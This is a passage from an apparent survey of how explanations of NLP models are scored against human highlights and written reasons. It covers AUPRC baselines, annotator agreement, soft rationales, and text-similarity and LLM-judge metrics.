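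A random ranking also scores above zero. In a long text, its AUPRC is close to the share of words that people marked, because a random selection of words has about that precision. In a short text, a marked word that is ranked near the top by chance raises the score more. Random rankings of the ten-word review average 0.53, although the human marked only 40% of the words.

DeYoung and colleagues reported results for a random baseline beside those of several attribution methods, including LIME and attention. Attention weights are numbers inside some neural networks that set how much each word contributes when the network combines the words.

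| Dataset | Share of words marked (training data) | Random AUPRC | Attention AUPRC | LIME AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence Inference | 1.3% | 0.014 | 0.506 | 0.014 |
| BoolQ | 6.6% | 0.074 | 0.525 | 0.073 |
| Movie Reviews | 9.4% | 0.259 | 0.417 | 0.280 |
| FEVER | 20.0% | 0.244 | 0.235 | 0.291 |
| MultiRC | 17.4% | 0.186 | 0.244 | 0.208 |
| CoS-E | 26.6% | 0.594 | 0.606 | 0.544 |
| e-SNLI | 27.3% | 0.357 | 0.395 | 0.513 |

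LIME scored 0.513 on e-SNLI, which is 0.156 above random. Its score on CoS-E was higher, at 0.544, but random scores reached 0.594 there, so LIME did worse than chance. Attention had the highest score of the three on CoS-E, but it beat random by only 0.012.

The random result for CoS-E is oddly high, given that people marked only about 27% of the words. Short texts raise the expected score, but not by enough to explain the result. For a text of 28 words with seven marked, random rankings should average about 0.33. DeYoung and colleagues do not explain the difference. The cause presumably affects the other methods' scores on CoS-E too, so the random result from the same experiment is a safer comparison than a theoretical one.

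The random baseline also depends on how much of the text annotators highlight. Brinner and Zarrieß report a random AUPRC of 0.316 on ERASER's exhaustively annotated test set for Movie Reviews. Against highlights as sparse as those in the original training reviews, a random ranking would score only about 0.1.

### Tied scores and software

On Evidence Inference, attention got an AUPRC of 0.506, while random scores and LIME both got 0.014. Attention's much higher score may be an artifact of the software.

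*Commonly used software tools produce conflicting and overly-optimistic AUPRC values* (Chen, Miao and colleagues, 2024) compares ten tools for calculating AUPRC. For one classifier of immune cells, the tools gave six different values between 0.416 and 0.684. When the researchers rescored the 13 entries in a competition to predict a complication of pregnancy, one team came first by some calculations and last by others.

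One cause is the treatment of ties. Words with the same score enter the selection together, which leaves a gap in the curve that some tools fill with a straight line. If a method gives every word the same score, the curve has only one real point, where recall is 1 and precision equals the share of marked words, $p$. A tool that starts the curve at a precision of 1 and draws a straight line to that point reports an area of $(1+p)/2$. For the ten-word review, that is 0.70, whereas average precision gives 0.40.

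With 1.4% of the words marked, the straight-line method gives 0.507, almost exactly attention's result on Evidence Inference. DeYoung and colleagues do not report how many scores were tied, so ties are only a possible explanation. This explanation fits another of their results: removing the words that attention ranked highest affected the model's confidence about as little as removing random words. On BoolQ, where attention scored 0.525, the straight-line method gives about 0.53.

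Preparing the scores can also create ties. For example, ferret, which calculates AUPRC with the straight-line method, has an option to replace all negative scores with zero. If a method gives half the words negative scores, this option ties all of those words at zero. Chen and colleagues recommend avoiding straight-line interpolation and stating which tool and version produced the result.

Some researchers instead use the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). It is the probability that a randomly chosen marked word scores higher than a randomly chosen unmarked one, with ties counting as half. Random scores get 0.5 on average, whatever share of the words people marked. *Rule of Thumb* (2026) uses AUROC for explanations of how GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, classified 1,600 of ERASER's film reviews. Chen and colleagues found that most tools produce consistent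 AUROC values, but consider AUPRC more sensitive when the target class is rare, especially to errors near the top of the ranking. Readers are most likely to see these errors, because an explanation usually displays only the highest-scoring words.

### Where to cut the ranking

Researchers have to choose how many words to keep when they display highlights or calculate token F1. *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement* (2024) lists earlier choices, which range from one to ten words or use a quarter of the average text length. It notes that keeping too few words can exclude important ones, and that keeping too many artificially raises the agreement between methods.

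Short texts can inflate IoU. If two methods each keep five words of a six-word sentence, they must share at least four, so their IoU is at least 0.67 even if their rankings are unrelated. Two random selections of five words from a 60-word text would usually share none.

Where human highlights exist, researchers often convert graded scores into a highlight by keeping as many top-scoring words as humans marked on average in the dataset. DeYoung and colleagues did this for some of their faithfulness tests. A fixed length can lower agreement scores even when the ranking is perfect, because people mark different amounts in different texts. In e-SNLI, they highlight about four words on average, with a standard deviation of three. Suppose a method ranks the words perfectly and a researcher always keeps four. If the human marked one word, precision is 0.25 and token F1 is 0.40. If the human marked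 seven, recall is 0.57 and token F1 is 0.73.

Brinner and Zarrieß report two alternatives. The first keeps as many top-ranked words as the human marked in each text. A perfect ranking then scores 1, but the method is given the correct length from the human highlights. The second averages token F1 over 19 cuts, from 5% to 95% of the words. Most of those cuts keep too many or too few words, so even a perfect ranking scores well below 1, or about 0.67 if the human marked 30% of the words. On Movie Reviews, their own method scored 0.544 with the human length and 0.466 with the 19 cuts, while random scores got 0.312 and 0.326. The 19-cut scores have a much narrower range, so the lower score does not mean worse agreement.

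The cutoff can also change which method appears to agree best with people. *Dynamic Top-k Estimation Consolidates Disagreement between Feature Attribution Methods* (Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens, 2023) compared six attribution methods with the highlights of three annotators per item in e-SNLI. With a fixed number of words, LIME and another method that alters the input agreed with people more than the gradient methods did. The gradient methods had to select more words to reach similar agreement.

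Kamp and colleagues then used the scores to decide how many words to keep. Their procedure keeps a word if its score is above the sentence average and higher than the scores of both neighbours. It kept 4.5 words on average for one method and 7.3 for another, and the advantage of the methods that alter the input disappeared. But two adjacent words cannot both score higher than their neighbours, so the procedure can never select a whole phrase such as "no sense whatsoever". Kamp and colleagues acknowledge that it may not capture how people group words into phrases, and ERASER's IoU F1 would penalize it heavily for that.

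Researchers who explain image classifiers use similar measures. ERASER took IoU from computer vision, where it compares two image regions by counting pixels instead of words. The pointing game keeps only the highest-scoring pixel and counts a hit if that pixel falls inside the region a person marked. The pointing game also has a chance baseline. If the marked region fills 40% of the image, a random pixel hits it 40% of the time.

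## When annotators give different reasons

The overlap scores compare a machine's highlights with one set of human highlights, but people who explain the same answer often mark different words. Suppose three annotators explain why this ten-word review is negative:

> The film was utterly dull and lifeless throughout, I thought

Annotator 1 marks words 4 and 5, "utterly dull". Annotator 2 marks words 4 to 7, "utterly dull and lifeless". Annotator 3 marks words 7 and 8, "lifeless throughout". All three selections are sensible, but no word appears in all of them. Before scoring an AI's explanation against these selections, a researcher needs to know how much the annotators agree and decide how to handle their disagreements.

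### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure is the share of words on which two annotators made the same decision. For Annotators 1 and 2, that is eight of the ten words, or 80%. Neither of them marked six of those eight. When annotators mark few words in a long text, this kind of agreement is high whichever words they mark. If two people each marked a random 1.4% of the words in a medical report, they would still agree on about 97% of the words.

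Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of matching decisions, and $p_e$ is the share expected if each annotator marked the same number of words at random. Annotator 1 marks 20% of the words and annotator 2 marks 40%. By chance, both would mark a word 8% of the time and both would skip it 48% of the time, so $p_e$ is 0.56 and kappa is (0.80 − 0.56) / 0.44, or 0.55. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. Annotators 1 and 3 mark none of the same words, and their kappa is −0.25.

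Kappa compares two annotators. Krippendorff's alpha works with any number of them and starts from disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

Two of the three annotators, chosen at random, disagree on a randomly chosen word of the review 33% of the time. The annotators made 30 decisions, eight of which were marks. If those eight marks were scattered at random, two annotators would disagree roughly 40% of the time. Alpha is therefore about 0.18.

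Both statistics can be low even when people rarely disagree. For *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, Nakamura, Tan and Yean (2026) each independently labeled texts from 14 political science studies. In four of the studies, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In each of these four, pairs of coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts on average, but alpha was below 0.45. Highlights are often just as sparse, so a few disputed words can produce a low alpha.

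### ERASER's agreement figures

DeYoung and colleagues report the following agreement between people for the ERASER datasets. They describe it as substantial or better throughout.

| Dataset | Cohen's kappa | Token F1 | Annotators per text | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 0.618 | 0.617 | 3 | 199 |
| CoS-E | 0.619 | 0.654 | 2 | 100 |
| Movie Reviews | 0.712 | 0.799 | 2 | 96 |
| MultiRC | 0.728 | 0.749 | 2 | 99 |
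| e-SNLI | 0.743 | 0.799 | 3 | 9,807 |
| FEVER | 0.854 | 0.871 | 2 | 24 |

Evidence Inference has no figure, because only one medical professional read each report.

The highest figure, for FEVER, comes from 24 of the dataset's roughly 4,100 documents. For FEVER, MultiRC and CoS-E, members of DeYoung's team marked a sample of texts and compared the result with the existing highlights. They knew the benchmark well, so two ordinary annotators might agree less. Agreement also varied widely around the averages. In CoS-E the standard deviation of kappa is 0.31, so on some questions people hardly agreed at all.

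For the other three datasets, DeYoung and colleagues compared each annotator with a majority vote that included the annotator's own, which inflates agreement. In the ten-word review, the majority marked words 4, 5 and 7. The average kappa is 0.13 between pairs of annotators but 0.58 between each annotator and that majority.

Movie Reviews had only two annotators, so it isn't obvious what a majority is. Measured against the majority, the annotators had an average precision of 0.693 and an average recall of 0.989. Probably a word counted only if both people marked it, which would mean that each of them had marked every word in the reference. The reported standard deviation for recall, 0.102, is what one would get if 95 reviews had perfect recall and the last had no shared words. On this reading, about 31% of the words each person marked were not marked by the other, and token F1 between the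 two people would be at most 0.69, compared with the 0.80 in the table.

For hate speech, Muscato and colleagues report an alpha of 0.49 for the highlights in HateXplain, where three annotators read each post, and 0.62 for those in HateBRXplain, where two experts did. These are lower than most of ERASER's kappas, but the gap may have little to do with the annotators, because alpha compares them with each other, while ERASER's kappas compare each annotator with a majority that he or she helped to form. Agreement on highlights doesn't simply follow agreement on labels. In HateXplain, alpha was lower for the labels (0.42) than for the highlights, while in HateBRXplain it was higher (0.75).

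### Why annotators disagree

Some disagreement is error, but error cannot account for most of the disagreement that Jiang, Tan and de Marneffe (2023) found in *Ecologically Valid Explanations for Label Variation in NLI*. They asked 48 native English speakers to choose labels for 122 sentence pairs in natural language inference (NLI), the kind of task in e-SNLI, and to explain their choices. Only six of the 1,415 explanations, from three pairs, showed that the annotator had misread the sentences. A misreading does not always show in an explanation, however, and error is probably more common elsewhere because Jiang and colleagues had controlled the quality of their workers.

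Vague instructions can cause much of the disagreement between annotators. Nakamura and colleagues rewrote the rules for a task about references to an adversary's domestic politics, adding clearer definitions and guidance for mixed cases. Agreement among the three coders, measured by alpha, rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders were sorting the same texts a second time under rules they had developed themselves, so other people might improve less. The task also involved labels, not highlights, although Rehman and colleagues saw a similar rise in agreement on highlights in X-MuTeST after further training.

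Higher agreement is not always an improvement. A rule to mark only the strongest phrase might get the three annotators of the ten-word review to agree, but they would still find the other phrases convincing. Nakamura and colleagues make the related point that forcing unclear texts into a category can raise agreement while making the labels less valid.

Annotators also disagree because a text can contain more evidence than anyone needs. "Utterly dull" and "lifeless" are each enough to show that the review is negative, and an annotator who marks one might accept the other. *Being Right for Whose Right Reasons?* (Thorn Jakobsen, Cabello and Søgaard, 2023) gives an example from CoS-E. The question is where one would find people standing in a line outside, and the answer is a bus depot. One person may justify this answer with "people standing", another with "a line outside", and a third with the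 whole phrase.

People can also read the same sentences differently. In one of Jiang and colleagues' pairs, the first sentence says that most pundits side with the television host George Stephanopoulos, who argues that only air strikes would be politically palatable. The second says that he has a very large following among pundits because of that stance. Two annotators chose "neutral". One pointed out that most pundits might be a small number, perhaps two out of three. The other accepted that he had a following but doubted that air strikes were the reason for it. They chose the same label but answered different questions. Jiang and colleagues found differences over what question a sentence addresses in 28 of the 122 pairs.

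### The same label for different reasons

Jiang and colleagues counted 16 cases, about 13% of their pairs, in which annotators chose the same label but gave very different explanations. *LiTEx* (2025) reports a much higher figure for e-SNLI. It sorts explanations into eight types, such as those based on word meanings, facts about the world, or something missing from the first sentence. Of 1,002 sentence pairs with three explanations each, 613 (61.2%) had more than one type. The share was highest for entailment, at 78%, and lowest for neutral pairs, at 48%.

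The two figures differ partly because they measure different things. Jiang and colleagues treated explanations as different if they focused on different parts of the sentences or made different assumptions. *LiTEx* puts "Tall and short are not the same" and "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" in different types because only the second mentions a logical conflict, though most readers would probably say both give the same reason. The 61% is therefore better read as variety in how people argue than as the share of cases where their reasons differ.

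Still, some of the differences in e-SNLI are real, and highlights can hide them. In one pair, two annotators both highlighted "sweatshirt" and "tank top". The first explained that people don't usually wear the two together, and the second that nobody wears a tank top in Alaska. Kappa for their highlights would be 1, although they gave different reasons. The reverse also happens, when people mark different words and then write much the same explanation. Agreement statistics for highlights measure whether people mark the same words, which is only part of having the same reason.

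Even one person's reasons can change while the answer stays the same. Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, used 225 sentence pairs in which the first sentence was originally a photo caption. Five annotators judged each pair, first with the caption and later with the photo in its place. Disagreement fell for 63 pairs and rose for 85, even though the photo could show what the caption left out.

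Riedler and colleagues then compared each annotator's two explanations for the 170 pairs where the pattern of disagreement had changed. In 234 cases the annotator kept both the label and the reason, and in another 157 the annotator kept the label but changed the reason, so a matching label is weak evidence of a matching reason. Annotators who kept their label probably changed their reason less often across the whole dataset, since the comparison left out the pairs whose labels had stayed the same.

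The annotators in this study were seldom guessing. On a scale from 1 to 6, their average confidence with the captions was 5.4 when all five agreed and still 4.7 when they split three to two. When people are confident and have reasons for both answers, adding annotators would measure the split more precisely but not remove it.

### Whose reasons

Differences between annotators may also come from their backgrounds. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues analysed annotations by 744 people in six groups, defined by ethnicity (Black, Latino or White) and age (under 36 or over 37). Each person labelled about ten texts and highlighted the evidence for each label. The texts came from CoS-E and from two sets of reviews, SST-2 and DynaSent. To separate differences in reasons from differences in labels, the researchers compared highlights only for the 522 of 1,243 texts that all six groups had labelled the same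 way.

Even on these texts, the groups highlighted somewhat different words. White annotators' highlights were on average the most similar to everyone else's, and young Black annotators' were the least similar, especially on the reviews. Thorn Jakobsen and colleagues then used two attribution methods to get highlights from 16 language models. On the reviews, the models' highlights generally agreed best with those of older annotators, though among White annotators of SST-2 they agreed better with those of the young. On CoS-E, agreement did not differ much between groups.

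The gaps between groups are modest. With one of the attribution methods, the models' average token F1 was 0.29, and the best-matched and worst-matched groups differed by 0.054 on average. Only one person from each group annotated each text, and each group had between 26 and 50 members per dataset, so a few unusual annotators could affect a group's result. Group membership was also not always clear. Many people whom the recruitment platform listed as Latino described themselves as White in the survey, and the researchers excluded them from the analysis. The study is better evidence that the choice of annotators can change an agreement score than for any particular ranking of the groups.

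Expertise may matter more than age or ethnicity in specialised work. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue that evaluations of plausibility usually ignore expertise. In their example, a layperson finds a medical explanation convincing because it uses technical terms, while a doctor sees that the reasoning is wrong. Averaging their opinions would produce a number that reflects neither person's view.

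Individual annotators also have their own habits of explanation. Chen, Hong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to imitate particular annotators' labels and explanations, and found that this captured each person's behaviour better than prompting did. If a model can learn an annotator's habits, at least some of the variation between annotators is systematic, and averaging over more texts won't remove it.

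### Turning several selections into one reference

Most overlap scores need a single reference, so researchers combine the annotators' selections, usually by majority vote on each word. They can also take the union, which contains every word that anyone marked, or score the machine against each annotator separately and average the results. Glockner and colleagues, working with whole sentences, compared each machine selection only with the closest human one.

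A soft rationale keeps the disagreement. It gives each word the share of annotators who marked it, so "dull" gets 2/3 and "throughout" gets 1/3. One way to calculate token F1 with these shares is

$$F1_{\text{soft}} = \frac{2\sum_i m_i s_i}{\sum_i m_i + \sum_i s_i}$$

where $s_i$ is the share for word $i$, and $m_i$ is 1 if the machine highlighted the word and 0 if it did not.

Suppose explanation X highlights "utterly dull" (words 4 and 5) and explanation Y highlights "utterly dull and lifeless throughout" (words 4 to 8). The table gives their token F1 under each rule.

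| Reference | X | Y | Higher score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority: words 4, 5 and 7 | 0.80 | 0.75 | X |
| Union: words 4 to 8 | 0.57 | 1.00 | Y |
| Average over the three annotators | 0.56 | 0.68 | Y |
| Closest annotator | 1.00 | 0.89 | X |
| Soft rationale | 0.57 | 0.70 | Y |

Every row uses the same explanations and annotators, so which explanation scores highest depends only on the rule for combining the annotators' markings. The union favours long explanations, because anything that any annotator marked counts as evidence. The closest-annotator rule suits texts with redundant evidence, where one good reason is enough, but it also rewards a machine for matching a single annotator who misread the text.

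Majority voting can also create passages that no annotator marked, which matters when the score compares whole passages. Here the majority reference consists of "utterly dull" and, separately, "lifeless", which no annotator marked on its own. Under ERASER's IoU F1, explanation Y matches neither passage and scores 0, while X scores 0.67. Keeping only the words that every annotator marked would leave nothing to score against.

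Scores against soft rationales are harder to interpret because a highlight usually cannot score 1. For the ten-word review, the highest possible soft F1 is 0.71, which comes from highlighting the three words the majority chose. A score of 0.70 is therefore close to the best possible for this review, but it would be mediocre for a text on which all annotators agreed.

A machine's explanations can also match people's explanations more closely than those match each other. The average token F1 between pairs of annotators is 0.33, about half of Y's average against the same three people. Y scores well because it includes the words the annotators chose most often, which no single annotator was trying to do. "Better than human" agreement therefore shows that the machine's explanation is close to the middle of the group, but doesn't show that its reasons are better than the annotators' reasons.

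Soft rationales also need enough annotators. With three annotators, the share who mark a word can take only four values, and with two it can take only three. Language models are an obvious way to get more annotations cheaply. Kulmizev, Lombart and colleagues (2026) tested how well models reproduce human variation in *Label and Explanation Variation in LLM-Based Annotation*. They gave models the original human instructions for an NLI task and treated each response as a separate participant. Groups of models could produce a distribution of labels similar to the human one, but they made peculiar judgments of their own and disagreed in different patterns. Their explanations were longer than people's and much less varied in style. Kulmizev and colleagues conclude that models should not simply replace human annotators where the variety of human judgment matters.

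### Do softer references work better?

Muscato and colleagues compared ways of representing human highlights as a reference for hate speech and concluded that softer representations generally give better results. They used about 20,000 English posts from HateXplain and 7,000 Portuguese comments from HateBRXplain, with a BERT model for each language.

They trained the models with two existing methods that use human highlights. Masked rationale prediction (MRP) first trains a model on partly hidden human highlights and then trains it to label posts. Supervised rational attention (SRA) trains the model to choose the right label and, at the same time, to direct its attention weights towards the words that people marked. The attention weights serve as the model's explanation.

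The researchers varied the form of the human highlights used in training. Hard highlights came from a majority vote, while soft ones kept a graded value for each word. The researchers placed the union of the highlights, a random sample of words, and the full text between these two. The table shows results for SRA, which generally agreed with people better than MRP did. The two soft versions use different loss functions, the formulas that penalise a model's errors during training.

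| Highlights used to train SRA | HateXplain: IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC | HateBRXplain: IoU-F1 | Token F1 | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 0.539 | 0.651 | 0.753 | 0.716 | 0.745 | 0.831 |
| Union | 0.484 | 0.612 | 0.764 | 0.321 | 0.556 | 0.763 |
| Random | 0.557 | 0.635 | 0.681 | 0.373 | 0.535 | 0.694 |
| Soft, cross-entropy loss | 0.372 | 0.474 | 0.725 | 0.105 | 0.322 | 0.663 |
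| Soft, KL-divergence loss | 0.530 | 0.681 | 0.798 | 0.429 | 0.655 | 0.814 |

The results for HateBRXplain contradict the general conclusion. The model trained on majority highlights scored best on all three measures, with an IoU-F1 of 0.716 compared with 0.429 for the better soft version. Muscato and colleagues acknowledge that hard highlights tended to work best for SRA on this dataset. One possible reason is that the two experts mostly agreed, so there was little disagreement for a soft rationale to preserve.

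The HateXplain results give the conclusion more support, since a soft version had the best token F1 and AUPRC. But the model trained on random words had the best IoU-F1. Muscato and colleagues count random highlights among the softer representations, although a random sample does not record how many people marked each word. The paper does not make clear whether the sample came from the whole post. If it did, this result is more a reason to doubt the score than to prefer soft references.

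The loss function made as much difference as the type of highlight. On HateBRXplain, the two soft versions of SRA, which used different loss functions, had IoU-F1 scores of 0.105 and 0.429. With MRP, whether soft highlights did better than majority highlights depended on the measure. On HateXplain, one soft version raised IoU-F1 from 0.141 to 0.498 but lowered AUPRC from 0.745 to 0.435.

Muscato and colleagues trained with a single random seed, the number that sets the random choices in training. The same method can score differently with different seeds, so without repeated runs nobody can tell whether a difference such as 0.557 against 0.539 comes from the method or the seed. Their significance tests compare hard measures with soft ones, such as IoU-F1 with AUPRC, so a significant result shows only that two formulas gave different numbers. The tests don't compare models trained on hard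 highlights with models trained on soft ones, so they don't resolve this uncertainty.

All of these scores also measure attention weights that the researchers had trained to match people. A high score for SRA shows that this training worked. Muscato and colleagues note that attention may not reflect how a model reaches its answer.

One of Muscato and colleagues' examples, a real post about immigration and refugees, shows the same pattern as explanations X and Y. Two of its three annotators called the post hate speech and the third called it offensive. The model trained on majority highlights selected exactly the six words that at least two annotators had marked, while the soft-trained model selected all nine words that anyone had marked. The researchers take this as a sign that soft training better captures the diversity of human reasons.

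The soft-trained model produced a longer highlight. Against the majority's words, the first model has a token F1 of 1.00 and the soft-trained model 0.80, and against the union the scores are reversed. Averaged over the three annotators, the first model is slightly ahead, with 0.87 against 0.82. The soft-trained model also labelled the post offensive, as the minority did.

People also disagree when they judge explanations directly. Muscato and colleagues had five people rate the soft-trained model's highlights for 40 English posts and found little agreement among them. For a post that mocks girls who join the Boy Scouts, two people gave the highlights 4 out of 5 for plausibility, and the other three gave 3, 2 and 1.

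## Comparing written explanations with human-written ones

Annotators who highlight a text all choose from the same words, but people who write out their reasons can use any words they like, and they can give quite different reasons that are all correct. Kayser and colleagues (2021), in *e-ViL*, a benchmark for written explanations of answers about pictures, give the example of the question "Is the girl happy?" One person might justify the answer "yes" by pointing to her broad smile and another by mentioning the goal her team has just scored, and the two explanations would have almost no words in common.

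A score for free text should accept both of those reasons. It should also notice when one small word reverses a reason. Suppose a person explains why the Corwin review is negative:

> The reviewer says the film is badly made and too slow

The table scores two machine explanations against this reference with two common measures of word overlap.

| Machine explanation | Correct? | Words found in the reference | ROUGE-1 | BLEU-2 |
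|---|---|---|---|---|
| The reviewer says the film is not badly made or too slow | No | 10 of 12 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| It is clumsily put together and drags | Yes | 2 of 7 | 0.22 | 0 |

Both measures strongly prefer the explanation that denies the two complaints.

### Counting shared words

ROUGE-1, in its usual form, is token F1 applied to two sentences instead of two highlights. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, also looks at runs of words:

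$$\text{BLEU-}N = \min\left(1,\, e^{1-r/c}\right)\,(p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}$$

Here $p_n$ is the share of the machine's $n$-word runs that also occur in the reference, $c$ is the length of the machine's text and $r$ is the length of the reference. The first factor penalizes texts shorter than the reference. For the wrong explanation, $p_1$ is 10/12 and $p_2$ is 7/11, which gives a score of 0.73. The correct explanation shares no pair of neighbouring words with the reference, so its score is 0.

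Collecting more than one human explanation per item helps a little. Camburu and colleagues collected three for each test item in e-SNLI, and a researcher can score the AI's explanation against the closest one. But three people will rarely think of every good reason, let alone every way of wording it.

### Comparing meanings

BERTScore tries to recognize paraphrases. It uses BERT to turn each word into a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on the word and its context, so that words with similar meanings tend to get similar vectors. It then pairs each word with the most similar word in the other text. If $H$ contains the vectors for the human explanation and $M$ those for the machine's, recall is

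$$R = \frac{1}{|H|}\sum_{h \in H} \max_{m \in M} \cos(h, m)$$

where $\cos$ measures how closely two vectors point in the same direction. Precision does the same for the machine's words, and F1 combines the two. "Clumsily" can now get credit for resembling "badly". But nearly every word of the wrong explanation still has an identical partner in the reference, so BERTScore could easily make the same mistake as BLEU. BLEURT, a related score, comes from a version of BERT trained specifically to rate how well one sentence matches another.

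To find out whether such scores track people's opinions, researchers ask people to rate a set of explanations and calculate the correlation between the scores and the ratings. Clinciu, Eshghi and Hastie (2021), in *A Study of Automatic Metrics for the Evaluation of Natural Language Explanations*, asked 85 people to explain three diagrams of Bayesian networks, which show how events affect each other's probability. Other volunteers rated the explanations for informativeness and clarity. The references were explanations that received top marks for both. Kayser and colleagues used 3,566 explanations that four models wrote for three picture datasets, and asked people whether each one justified the answer.

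The table gives Spearman correlations, which compare two rankings: 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

| Score | Bayesian networks, informativeness | Bayesian networks, clarity | VQA-X | e-SNLI-VE | VCR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.13 | 0.10 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.04 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.05 |
| METEOR | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| BERTScore | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.19 | 0.14 |
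| BLEURT | 0.39 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.13 |

BERTScore usually does better than counting words, but none of these correlations is high. The figures for Bayesian networks are probably inflated, because Clinciu and colleagues first removed the explanations on which raters were evenly or almost evenly split between good and bad.

The choice of dataset matters more than the choice of score. VQA-X contains simple questions about pictures, and people can often guess its explanations from the answer alone ("because she is riding a wave" for "surfing"). The questions in VCR are about what characters in film scenes are thinking or might do next, which leaves room for many explanations. Similarity scores therefore work best when there is only one obvious explanation, and fail when an explanation has to go beyond the obvious.

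Two explanations from the Bayesian network study show how the scores can fail. Raters gave one, which ends "cost then buys??", 2 out of 7 for informativeness and 1.5 for clarity. They gave the other 7 for both. Both explanations had a BERTScore of 0.20, and the worse one had the higher ROUGE-1, 0.36 against 0.25. BLEURT did rank them in the same order as the raters.

Similarity scores seem to measure fluency better than substance. In *Explanation Regeneration via Information Bottleneck* (2022), BLEU and BERTScore agreed well with human judgments of the grammar of explanations for commonsense questions, but not with judgments of whether the explanations were sufficient or concise. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) describes a model that added details found in neither the picture nor the sentence it was explaining, and the model's METEOR and BERTScore results did not reveal this.

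The scores are more useful for comparing whole systems. *CUS-QA* (2025) tested them on factual questions. On text questions, system averages for BLEU and ROUGE-L correlated above 0.85 with people's judgments of correctness, but the scores were much less reliable for single answers. Averaging over many answers removes much of the noise, but not a consistent bias toward one system's style. The correlation may well be lower for explanations, which vary more than factual answers do.

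### Asking people, with or without a rubric

Researchers judge automatic scores against people's ratings, but those ratings are often unreliable. In *ChatGPT Rates Natural Language Explanation Quality Like Humans*, Huang, Kwak and colleagues (2024) first hired Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate explanations, and the workers' agreement was low (alpha = 0.139). They then hired graduate students, trained them with examples of good and bad explanations, and kept those who passed a test. The students agreed much more (alpha = 0.721). As with the hate speech annotators who redid their highlights, part of the improvement comes from teaching raters a shared standard, which other readers may not hold.

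*Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) replaces an overall rating with a rubric of yes/no questions. Evaluators first check that an explanation states a choice and gives a reason, then check its grammar, word choice, cohesion, conciseness, appropriateness and coherence. An explanation that passes can move up a level if it also offers plausible evidence. Evaluators apply the same questions to human and model explanations, rather than using a human explanation as the reference.

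Two evaluators who used the rubric agreed at 0.86 on the type of explanation and 0.88 on the detailed questions. Galvan-Sosa and colleagues designed this agreement measure for the rubric's levels, so the numbers are not directly comparable with alpha. The measure was also lenient with language models, which tended to put most explanations in the same category. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 0.84 and 0.86 on it, but only 0.476 on a second measure designed to correct for that tendency.

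The rubric identifies faults that a single score hides. Nearly all the model explanations that failed at the basic level failed because they were not concise. Explanations by the study's professional language assessors failed mostly on grammar, and those by the other human writers failed mostly on coherence.

Good ratings do not guarantee that an explanation is useful. Kunz, Jirénius and colleagues (2022), in *Human Ratings Do Not Reflect Downstream Utility*, trained two versions of GPT-2, an early language model, to explain answers to commonsense questions. Raters found valid reasoning in 28.5% of one version's explanations and 10.7% of the other's. The better-rated version also had the higher BERTScore, a measure of text similarity, at 0.31 to 0.25. But a classifier trained to use the explanations answered 46.0% of the questions correctly with that version's explanations and 46.8% with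 the other's, so neither the ratings nor BERTScore predicted the result. Helping a classifier is a narrow kind of usefulness, however, and people might have benefited more from the valid explanations.

### Language models as judges

A language model can also do the rating. The researcher gives it the question, the answer, the machine's explanation and the criteria, and can add the human explanation as a reference. The model could, in principle, detect that "not badly made" contradicts the reference and that "drags" means "too slow". *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?* (2026), which tested models on statistics problems, found that language-model judges' scores correlated much more closely with human scores than any traditional score did, including BLEU and BERTScore.

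The closest test of judging with a reference is *CUS-QA*, a set of factual questions with reference answers. Language-model judges' scores for individual answers correlated with human scores at about 0.6 to 0.8. Most studies of judges for explanations gave the model no reference, so they show how well it imitates a human rater but not whether a human explanation would help it judge.

Huang and colleagues had GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT in 2023, rate 300 human-written explanations. Its ratings correlated with those of the trained students at 0.64 to 0.89, depending on the dataset and criterion. It did best when it only had to separate low from high quality, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 1.00. But for explanations of why posts are hateful, its F1 scores were close to the study's baseline, at 0.97 for informativeness and 0.95 for clarity, compared with 0.96 for both. The difference was larger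 on e-SNLI, where GPT-3.5 scored 0.88 for informativeness and the baseline scored 0.60.

Results from 2026 are mixed, although the models are much more capable. *XAI-Arena* (Hu Fleischhauer, Zharova and colleagues, 2026) reports a correlation of 0.693 between a model's ratings and people's, but for the output of LIME and similar methods, not free text. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?* (2026), no judge's ratings of self-explanations correlated significantly with those in a user study. The best correlation was 0.498 (p = 0.100), which implies only about twelve data points, too few to detect a moderate relation reliably. Two of the judges still correlated with each other at 0.862 on trustworthiness, so agreement among judges is no substitute for checking them against people.

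Judges seem to do better on concrete questions. *From Program Slices to Causal Clarity* (2026) compared three judges with twelve people on 24 explanations of software failures. The judges were a good stand-in for people when rating whether an explanation identified the cause and helped with a fix. They passed about 90% of the explanations on brevity, while people passed 58%.

### How good the references are

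Any score that uses a reference assumes that the human explanation is worth matching. For CoS-E, that assumption is mostly false. *Explain Yourself! Leveraging Language Models for Commonsense Reasoning* (2019), which introduced the dataset, acknowledges that many explanations remained noisy after quality checks. In *Investigating the Benefits of Free-Form Rationales*, Sun, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2022) sorted all 1,221 explanations in the CoS-E development set and found that 88% add no background knowledge. Some only repeat the answer, such as "discount shop retail shop" for the question of where to find a cheap book. Others explain nothing, such as "This word is most relevant" for the question of why someone would like a large house, where the answer is "lots of space".

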